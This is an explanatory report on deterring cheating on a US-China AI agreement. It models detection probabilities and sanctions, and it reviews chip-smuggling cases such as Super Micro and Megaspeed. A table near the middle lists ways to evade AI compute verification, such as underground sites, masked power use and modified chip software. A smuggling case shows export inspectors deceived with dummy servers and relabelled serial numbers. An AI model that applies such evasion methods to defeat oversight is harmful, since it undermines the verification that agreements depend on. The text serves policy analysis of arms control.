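# Verification, chip denial and sanctions as ways to make cheating on an AI agreement a losing bet

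## Why a state would cheat on an AI agreement, and what would stop it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit its member states to limits on AI development, such as a cap on the size of the largest systems or a ban on certain kinds of research. Like every arms control agreement, it would face the problem of defection, in which a member breaks the agreement, secretly or openly. A member that cheats while its rivals comply may gain an advantage over them.

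Three tools could make cheating a losing bet. Verification is any method one party uses to check whether another is keeping the agreement, and it raises the chance of catching a cheat in time. Hardware denial keeps chips, or the machines that make them, from a state, which limits what it can build if it cheats. Sanctions are economic penalties that states impose or threaten in response to conduct, and they increase what a cheating state loses if it is caught.

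### Why proposals fix on compute

Developers need computing power, or compute, both to train an AI model, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data, and to run the finished model for users. Most compute comes from specialised AI chips, and the best-known designer of these chips is the American company Nvidia. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

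Chips are easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy code, data and research ideas at almost no cost, and the copying leaves little trace. Chips are expensive physical objects, a large data centre costs billions of dollars, and very few firms can make the most advanced chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the Dutch company ASML, which makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the latest generation. An inspector who counts those machines in a factory can put an upper bound on the number of chips it produces.

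Wasil and colleagues expect two main kinds of violation. One is an unauthorised data centre, either larger than permitted or in an unreported location. The other is an unauthorised training run, such as one that exceeds a limit on total FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). A satellite can photograph a building, but a forbidden training run inside a permitted data centre may look from outside like any other work. A compute limit also becomes less effective over time if developers learn to get the same result from fewer operations.

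### Where the diplomacy stands

No agreement limiting AI development is in force between the United States and China. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump ruled out anything stronger, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

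By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting carried by VOA (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the coming Shenzhen talks would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

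Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both governments fully honour it, it restricts how they use AI in war but not how they develop it. In the week of the meeting, Washington also tightened its chip controls, and Beijing warned of countermeasures while keeping to the trade truce for the time being (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

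Proposals from outside government go further. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the request and made 23 recommendations, including a consortium to prototype verification technology, a fully verifiable data centre, compute monitoring by intelligence agencies without the other side's help, and the use of the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. These steps would prepare for an agreement that no government has yet drafted. Evidence about cheating therefore has to come largely from export controls and nuclear arms control, and it applies imperfectly to AI.

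### The expected value of cheating

A state that has joined an agreement might consider a covert project, meaning AI development on undeclared compute. In the comparison here, complying has a value of zero, and everything else is measured against it.

- G is the gain from cheating that succeeds, relative to complying.
- c is the cost of cheating: the hidden site, the smuggled chips, the secrecy.
- p is the chance of timely detection, meaning discovery early enough to stop the violator from securing most of the gain.
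- r is the share of G that the state keeps if the monitors catch it.
- S is the penalty.
- q is the chance that other states impose the penalty.

With probability 1 − p the project escapes timely detection and yields G. With probability p the monitors find it, and the state keeps rG but expects to lose qS. It pays c either way. Cheating therefore pays if

(1 − p)G + p(rG − qS) − c > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives G − c > p[G(1 − r) + qS], so cheating stops paying once p rises above

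p* = (G − c) / (G(1 − r) + qS)

This fraction is the break-even detection probability. The numerator is the state's net gain from undetected cheating, and the denominator is what it loses if caught, which is the forfeited part of the gain plus the expected penalty.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI project. Only the direction and rough size of the changes matter. Every row uses c = 5 and S = 100.

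| Case | G | r | q | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Penalty almost certain | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Hardware denial shrinks the gain | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Cheat keeps half the gain when caught | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Gain ten times larger | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | none (117%) |

In the starting case, monitors would have to catch 95/130 of covert projects, or about 73 per cent. Raising q to 0.9 lowers that to 95/170, or about 56 per cent. Cutting G to 40 while q stays at 0.5 lowers it to 35/82, or about 43 per cent. Denial has the largest effect here, but that depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and a 60 per cent cut in the gain is a lot to expect from export controls. Denial also removes a possible penalty, since a state that already withholds its chips cannot threaten to withhold them in response to cheating.

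The formula depends on the size and certainty of punishment only through their product, qS. For a state that cares only about its average outcome, a penalty of 180 with a 50% chance of being imposed deters as well as a penalty of 100 with a 90% chance. In practice, a larger penalty may be less certain, because heavy trade sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, which can make the threat less believable.

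The chance p covers the whole life of the project. Suppose monitors have a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing a hidden site, independently of the months before. The chance that they find it within a year is 72 per cent, about the break-even level of the starting case, but within six months it is only 47 per cent. Monitoring that is roughly enough to deter a slow project therefore leaves a fast one well worth trying. Deterrence also depends on what the would-be cheat believes p to be, so monitoring that its owner keeps entirely secret may catch violators without deterring any.

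### Decisive gains and false accusations

Detection can deter cheating only if p* is at most 1, which by the formula requires rG ≤ c + qS. This means that what a cheating state keeps after discovery must not exceed its costs plus the penalty it expects. With the other terms at their starting values, the condition fails once G passes 275, and a state would then cheat even if it were certain of discovery.

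When the gain is 1,000, a fixed penalty matters little. No detection rate could deter cheating unless discovery stripped away at least 94.5 per cent of the gain. Even if discovery stripped away all of it, the break-even p would be 95 per cent, and doubling the penalty to 200 would lower that only to 90. Deterrence in such a case requires detection that is almost certain and comes early enough to destroy the gain. Treating S and q as fixed also makes deterrence look easier than it may be, because a state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to block or withstand the penalty.

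It is unclear whether the gain from a covert AI project would be decisive, and much of the disagreement over AI agreements stems from this question. The argument for a very large gain depends on automated AI research. If AI systems could improve AI systems, a short lead could widen quickly. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards that automation, but how much acceleration would follow is less well understood. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, IFP reports, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Governments can interpret this evidence differently, and one that believes the gain would be decisive will cheat at a chance of detection that would deter one that doesn't.

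Fear can also raise G, the gain from cheating. If a state expects its rival to cheat, complying would mean falling behind, so G includes avoiding that loss.

So far the model has punished only the guilty. Suppose instead that a compliant state has a chance f of a false accusation, with the same penalty and the same odds of its being imposed. Complying is then worth −fqS rather than zero, and the break-even point becomes

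p* = (G − c + fqS) / (G(1 − r) + qS)

In the starting case, a false-accusation rate of 10 per cent raises the break-even p from 73 to 77 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent raises it to 81. These increases are moderate, but false accusations also limit what larger penalties can achieve. As the penalty grows, p* falls towards f but never below it. Punishment deters only to the extent that cheating increases a state's risk of being punished. A monitoring system that raises alarms too readily can therefore catch more cheats and still deter poorly, and it gives honest states a reason to stay out of the agreement.

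### What happens after detection

The terms S, q and r all concern what happens after monitors detect a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this when most of the debate was about how to detect violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he told a wider public that a violator will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) quotes the passage in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, which sets out the argument and tests it against four decades of later experience.

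Iklé distinguished punitive measures from restorative ones, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement. He thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent, because a cheat who faces nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". The model supports this view. If discovery wipes out the whole gain but adds no penalty, r and S are both zero, and the break-even p in the starting case is 95 per cent. It is below 100 per cent only because cheating costs something. For AI, the obvious restorative response is for the injured state to resume its own development. This might not restore much, since the cheat keeps whatever head start it has built up.

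Punitive measures go beyond restoration. Iklé had in mind renewed military spending and an end to negotiated restraint, which could leave the violator worse off in the long run than if it had complied. The state that carries out these measures must also accept a heavier defence burden and risk a sharper arms competition, so they deter a potential violator only if it believes the state will do so.

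Iklé gave several reasons to doubt that belief, each of which lowers q. The injured state may value other policies more than responding to a violation that has already happened. People around the world soon forget the violation. The violator can exploit the weaknesses of the international organisations that are supposed to act. Iklé also expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. His point about competing policies closely fits current relations between Washington and Beijing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States does not want to decouple economically from China. A government with that aim has a continuing reason to overlook a violation when the evidence is uncertain.

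Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee. The first is that an accuser may fail to prove its case. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and its failure to make the case led many allies to doubt American claims about violations. The second is that a violation may threaten only some of the parties. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. A coalition to punish a covert AI project could run into both problems. The evidence might be intelligence that the state holding it will not publish, and many states might see the matter as a quarrel between two great powers.

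Yet Roberts does not find Iklé's pessimism fully confirmed. Between 1961 and 2001 the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own compliance bodies, and governments got better at acting together and at aiming sanctions at particular firms. How often such penalties have changed a state's course is a separate question.

### Inspection games

The model treats p as fixed, but p depends on how hard the monitors look, and the monitors have interests of their own. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. The inspector wants to avoid the expense of inspecting when the other side is honest, and the other side wants to cheat when no inspector is coming. If either were predictable, the other would exploit it. In the stable outcome, both choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

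An example, again with invented numbers, shows the consequence. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 2, catching a violation is worth 100 to it, and each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing violation. In the starting case above, the inspector must inspect 81 per cent of the time to bring p up to 73 per cent. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 2/90, or about 2 per cent, so in equilibrium the state cheats about 2 per cent of the time. If the penalty becomes almost certain, with q at 0.9, the inspector needs to inspect only 62 per cent of the time, but the state cheats as often as before.

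That result assumes the inspector is free to inspect less often. An inspector committed in advance to a rate slightly above 81 per cent would always make cheating a losing choice. This is one reason to write monitoring duties into a treaty instead of leaving them to each year's budget. START I, a nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities, as Wasil and colleagues note, and a permanent presence removes the temptation to skip a visit.

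### What monitoring gives away

Arms control is rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) suggests this is because monitoring strong enough to reassure one side may expose too much of the other. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no prohibited weapons, for example, also learn how to attack it. States therefore can't always make an agreement work by adding more monitoring.

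Their formal model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each period the arming state can invest at a cost k, with a chance λ that the effort succeeds. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Compliance brings a reward, which the watching state withdraws if it learns of cheating. Write R for the largest reward it can afford, W for what the arming state can secure by conflict once it has the new weapons, V for what it gets under punishment, and δ for the weight that both states put on the next period. For a deal without inspections, the arming state keeps its word only if

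δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left-hand side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the advantage it brings, minus the cost. This closely resembles the expected-value condition above but favours deterrence more. A state that cheats successfully still loses the reward, because success reveals the cheating, whereas in the simpler model a project that escapes timely detection goes unpunished. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitors miss some violations but never accuse the innocent.

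Accepting more monitoring raises τ and makes this condition easier to meet. It may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the inspected state. If the shift is large enough, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. A workable agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reassure the watching state without endangering the inspected one, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

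Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, they argue, because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France refused broad limits without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, whose construction states could follow through espionage. In the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself, and the two agreed to inspections only where both thought these would expose little. The Cold War case is stronger evidence than the Iraqi one, because what the treaties covered is on record, while the Iraqi case relies heavily on motives, which are harder to document than conduct.

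The trade-off would probably vary with the kind of AI monitoring. Counting the chips in a building reveals little about their use, but closely inspecting a training run could expose trade secrets, new methods or military work, and the leading state would have the most to lose. Trump made this point after the September summit, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News.

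*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States that want to curb a military competition do not want to give up the valuable civilian uses, which complicates agreements. AI chips are an extreme case, since the same chips serve hospitals, banks and armies. Rivals still sometimes accept intrusive checks. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, traces some arms control to uncertainty from domestic political change, such as new leadership or social unrest.

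### Remote, access-based and hardware-based verification

An early taxonomy of AI verification by Wasil and colleagues lists ten methods and ways to evade each one. It sorts the methods into three groups by whose consent they need, which roughly indicates how much exposure each method requires.

| Group | Method | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Satellite and infrared imaging | Build underground, release heat into a large body of water |
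| Remote | Whistleblowers | Impose secrecy, keep the staff small |
| Remote | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use, place the site inside a power plant |
| Remote | Customs data | Make chips at home, use older ones |
| Remote | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-based | Data centre inspections | Hide hardware, doctor the logs |
| Access-based | Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
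| Access-based | AI developer inspections | Conceal code, move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-based | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip, fake its location |
| Hardware-based | Reporting by the chip itself | Modify the chip's built-in software, spread the training out |

Wasil and colleagues call the remote methods "national technical means". Arms controllers usually reserve that term for a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception, which doesn't need the monitored state's permission. Wasil and colleagues also include informants and trade records, which don't need that permission either. These methods suit the search for large undeclared sites. They are much weaker against violations in software, because a site's estimated electricity use can give a rough estimate of its computing power but reveals little about which model the operators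 are training.

Access-based methods can reveal more if the inspected state agrees to them. Inspectors could match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory, read records of training runs and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors see, so that they can rule out a forbidden run without learning exactly what the permitted ones are for. If that worked, it would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The chips would also have to keep trustworthy logs, because an inspector walking through a data centre cannot otherwise tell what they did last month.

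Hardware-based methods build the check into the chip. They could report a violation without a visit from inspectors, but the countries that make advanced chips would have to agree on common rules, and the methods would not cover the many chips already in use without such features. Several also need years of research.

Wasil and colleagues compiled the list from the literature and informal interviews with experts, and they present it as a starting point. They give no detection probabilities, so a government cannot use the list to work out whether it has reached its break-even p. Because each method has weaknesses, they propose layering several so that one covers the gaps in another. If the methods fail independently, four of them, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a covert project, would together catch it 76 per cent of the time, slightly above the 73 per cent of the starting case.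 But a careful cheat will look for measures that defeat several methods at once. An underground site with its own power station and domestically made chips would make satellite images, grid data and customs records all less useful, and the combined chance of detection could then be much closer to 30 per cent than to 76.

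## What chip smuggling into China shows about counting chips

A covert AI project needs chips, so monitors could look for one by tracking chips. If they knew how many AI chips had been made worldwide and could find most of them, they could investigate what happened to the rest. No international body keeps such a count. The closest test of the idea comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there.

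### From lithography machine to resale

Production begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only ASML makes the most advanced type, and it knows how many it has sold and to whom. A chip factory builds up the circuits layer by layer over several months, until each wafer holds a few dozen large processors. Nvidia has no factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of its chips, so TSMC's production records cover much of the world's supply. Some processors on a wafer are usually faulty, so a count of wafers gives only an upper limit on the number of working processors until the monitor also knows how many passed their tests.

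An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and their sales offer a second way to count processors. Each H100 uses five stacks, so a monitor who knows how many stacks went into H100s can check the number of processors Nvidia reports. TSMC also does most of Nvidia's packaging, the next step, which joins processor and memory into a single unit. The finished unit may then make several trips for testing before it reaches a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These trips can give a smuggler an innocent explanation for an odd route.

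Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte then build the chips into servers, often eight to a server, or into racks of 72. Each maker knows the serial numbers of its machines and the names of its customers. A server may change hands several times after that, so the records of where it went are spread across different companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries rather than to the companies that use them.

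Nvidia claims to track all sales of its chips, including second-hand sales of older models, according to its spokesman John Rizzo in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (2025). If so, governments do not have that information. Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Nvidia in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers, and his government admits that it has no specific law against re-exporting chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). To close part of this gap, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, require a notice every time a controlled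 chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner.

### How a chip ledger would work

A ledger would compare the number of chips made with the number that monitors can explain:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips in known installations − chips retired − chips lost

Nuclear inspectors do a similar subtraction for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for". AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so a chip ledger needs a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a given stock of chips.

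The first entry below is roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025, as implied by Epoch AI's figures, and the rest are invented.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made | 22,000,000 |
| In known installations | 21,100,000 |
| Retired | 700,000 |
| Lost or destroyed | 100,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 100,000 |

The remainder of 100,000 H100-equivalents is less than half of one per cent of production, and could be a covert cluster or a mistake in the count. If the production figure is 1 per cent too low, factories made 220,000 more than the ledger records, and 320,000 are missing. If it is 1 per cent too high, monitors have apparently found more chips than factories made. A ledger with an error of this size could also balance while 220,000 H100-equivalents were hidden. Even if monitors could trace 98.5 per cent of the stock, 330,000 would remain untraced.

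Suppose the monitors know that their remainder has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent of production, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is about 362,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would then set off the alarm only 12 per cent of the time. To catch it 73 per cent of the time, the break-even level in the earlier starting case, the monitors would have to cut the typical error to about 0.2 per cent. Even with the original 1 per cent error, they would catch a larger project of 660,000 H100-equivalents 91 per cent of the time.

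Monitors could avoid much of this problem by listing each chip by serial number, with an owner who must account for it. Then an error elsewhere in the ledger could not cancel out a missing chip. Monitors would still need to confirm that each listed chip is physically there, and smugglers have already found ways to defeat that check.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips in other countries that Chinese companies rented over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed.

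Epoch AI uses two kinds of evidence. One concerns diversion, the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or place to an undeclared one. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 contain allegations about roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It is very unsure of this figure, giving a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

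The estimate of smuggled chips depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI treats the largest case as between half and fully true, and the next largest as anywhere between zero and fully true. A rough calculation that takes the midpoints, adds the smaller cases and applies Epoch AI's general 80 per cent allowance for accuracy gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by a detection rate of 24.5 per cent gives roughly 620,000, compared with a median of about 530,000 in Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each input at random many times. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10 per cent and 190,000 with a rate of 80 per cent.

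The other kind of evidence comes from resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through them. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 in a year, which implies a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate from the resale evidence is that about 700,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in total through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

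CNAS had already estimated smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the numbers implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, later extended the CNAS work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results:

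| Estimate | Year | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median and range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips, because Epoch AI thinks newer and faster models made up a larger share of the smuggled chips. The similar chip counts are weaker confirmation than they appear, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's method and some of its inputs. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, all three estimates share the error.

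### From order to discovery

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming the manufacturer. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Super Micro confirmed its links to the three men and noted that prosecutors had not charged the company.

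Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents named the buyer as the final user. At least $510 million worth of servers reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

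When Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, they found dummy servers in a rented warehouse, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of these dummies during the scheme. They used some of the same ones again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors arrived, surveillance cameras recorded the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on the replicas.

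Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. Sun later pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The article reports that the scheme began around October 2023 and that the staging for the government inspection took place in December 2025. Liaw pleaded not guilty.

A ledger based on paperwork would have shown nothing wrong here. The manufacturer had recorded the sale, the declared buyer had confirmed delivery, and boxes with the right serial numbers were in the right warehouse. An inspector could have caught the deception only by switching the machines on, opening them, or relying on chips that could report their location.

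Another case began with smaller orders. In October 2026 authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment. Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an associate soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China. If so, an official in the transit country had written notice of the diversion. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to China to 2023 and 2024, roughly two to three years before the arrest.

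Insiders can also undermine a vendor's records. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The nine included Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom prosecutors called the "central figure".

### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

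Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips through November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports, without a known location. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

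Nobody has publicly shown where the 50,000 chips went. Some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the chips could have reached China. Reuters later examined 110 Megaspeed contracts, orders and financing documents from 2024 and 2025 that described $13.3 billion of business in Nvidia hardware. The documents contained no proof of illegal shipments to China, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026).

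MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out a site check with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to New York Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission for shipments to Megaspeed. The US did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

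That same week Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder had one of Nvidia's most powerful systems, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Chinese company had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan, and the loan documents listed its serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had made the rack. The data centre also had 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, but these were harder to trace because the documents didn't list their serial numbers. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site.

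Gigabyte then checked its records and found that it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte could trace the serial number to the first sale within days, but it had no record of what happened to the rack afterwards. The discovery also depended on the owner's need for a loan, and a covert state project would have no reason to file its serial numbers with a bank.

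Customs records have a different weakness, which is that a false description may hide a shipment from anyone who doesn't compare the entries. In May 2025 a company at the same Shanghai site received a consignment from Malaysia worth $11 million. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price of about $264,000 per unit was far too high for a chassis. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is about 0.5% of the value of the orders in the Super Micro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it counted only chips that the records name explicitly.

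### What the known cases imply about detection

The 282,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations are about 43 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. That share can't be used as a covert project's chance of discovery. Much of the 282,000 remains unproven, and some of those chips may never have reached China. The share also partly reflects Epoch AI's assumption about how much smuggling goes unnoticed, because the estimate depends on it.

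The resale estimate is a fairer comparison because it doesn't use the assumed detection rate. The discounted known total of about 153,000 is 22 per cent of the resale median, and between 7 and 67 per cent across the estimate's whole range. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from very little smuggling coming to light to most of it doing so.

Even the known total is uncertain, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up almost nine-tenths of it. Without the Super Micro case, the known share of the 660,000 median would have been 21 per cent instead of 43. New cases also keep adding to the total. The list that Epoch AI published in April doesn't include the Lui case, and at the price of his 27-server order, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s.

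These percentages are shares of chips, but a state deciding whether to cheat cares about the whole project. Suppose a project needs 20 shipments and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery. Monitors would find 5 per cent of the chips on average, but they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one shipment. That favours the monitors, though paperwork intercepted in Malaysia may not lead them to a building in China. Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier deliveries. This raises the share of chips that are eventually discovered, but it doesn't shorten the time between delivery and discovery.

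The delays in the known cases are long. In the Super Micro case, 29 months passed between the alleged start of the scheme and the charges, and the Shanghai rack came to light about a year after Gigabyte shipped it. Counting to the date of public charges somewhat overstates the delay, since investigators may know about a scheme long before they announce it. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and the indictment. But if a covert project could finish within a year of receiving its chips, most of these discoveries would have come too late to count towards p, the chance of timely detection.

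Smugglers are also an imperfect stand-in for a state. They have to advertise to find customers, which is how journalists found them, while a state project could buy quietly through one trusted agent. On the other hand, the monitors have worked with little money, and governments relying on an AI agreement for their security would presumably spend more. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than twice what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

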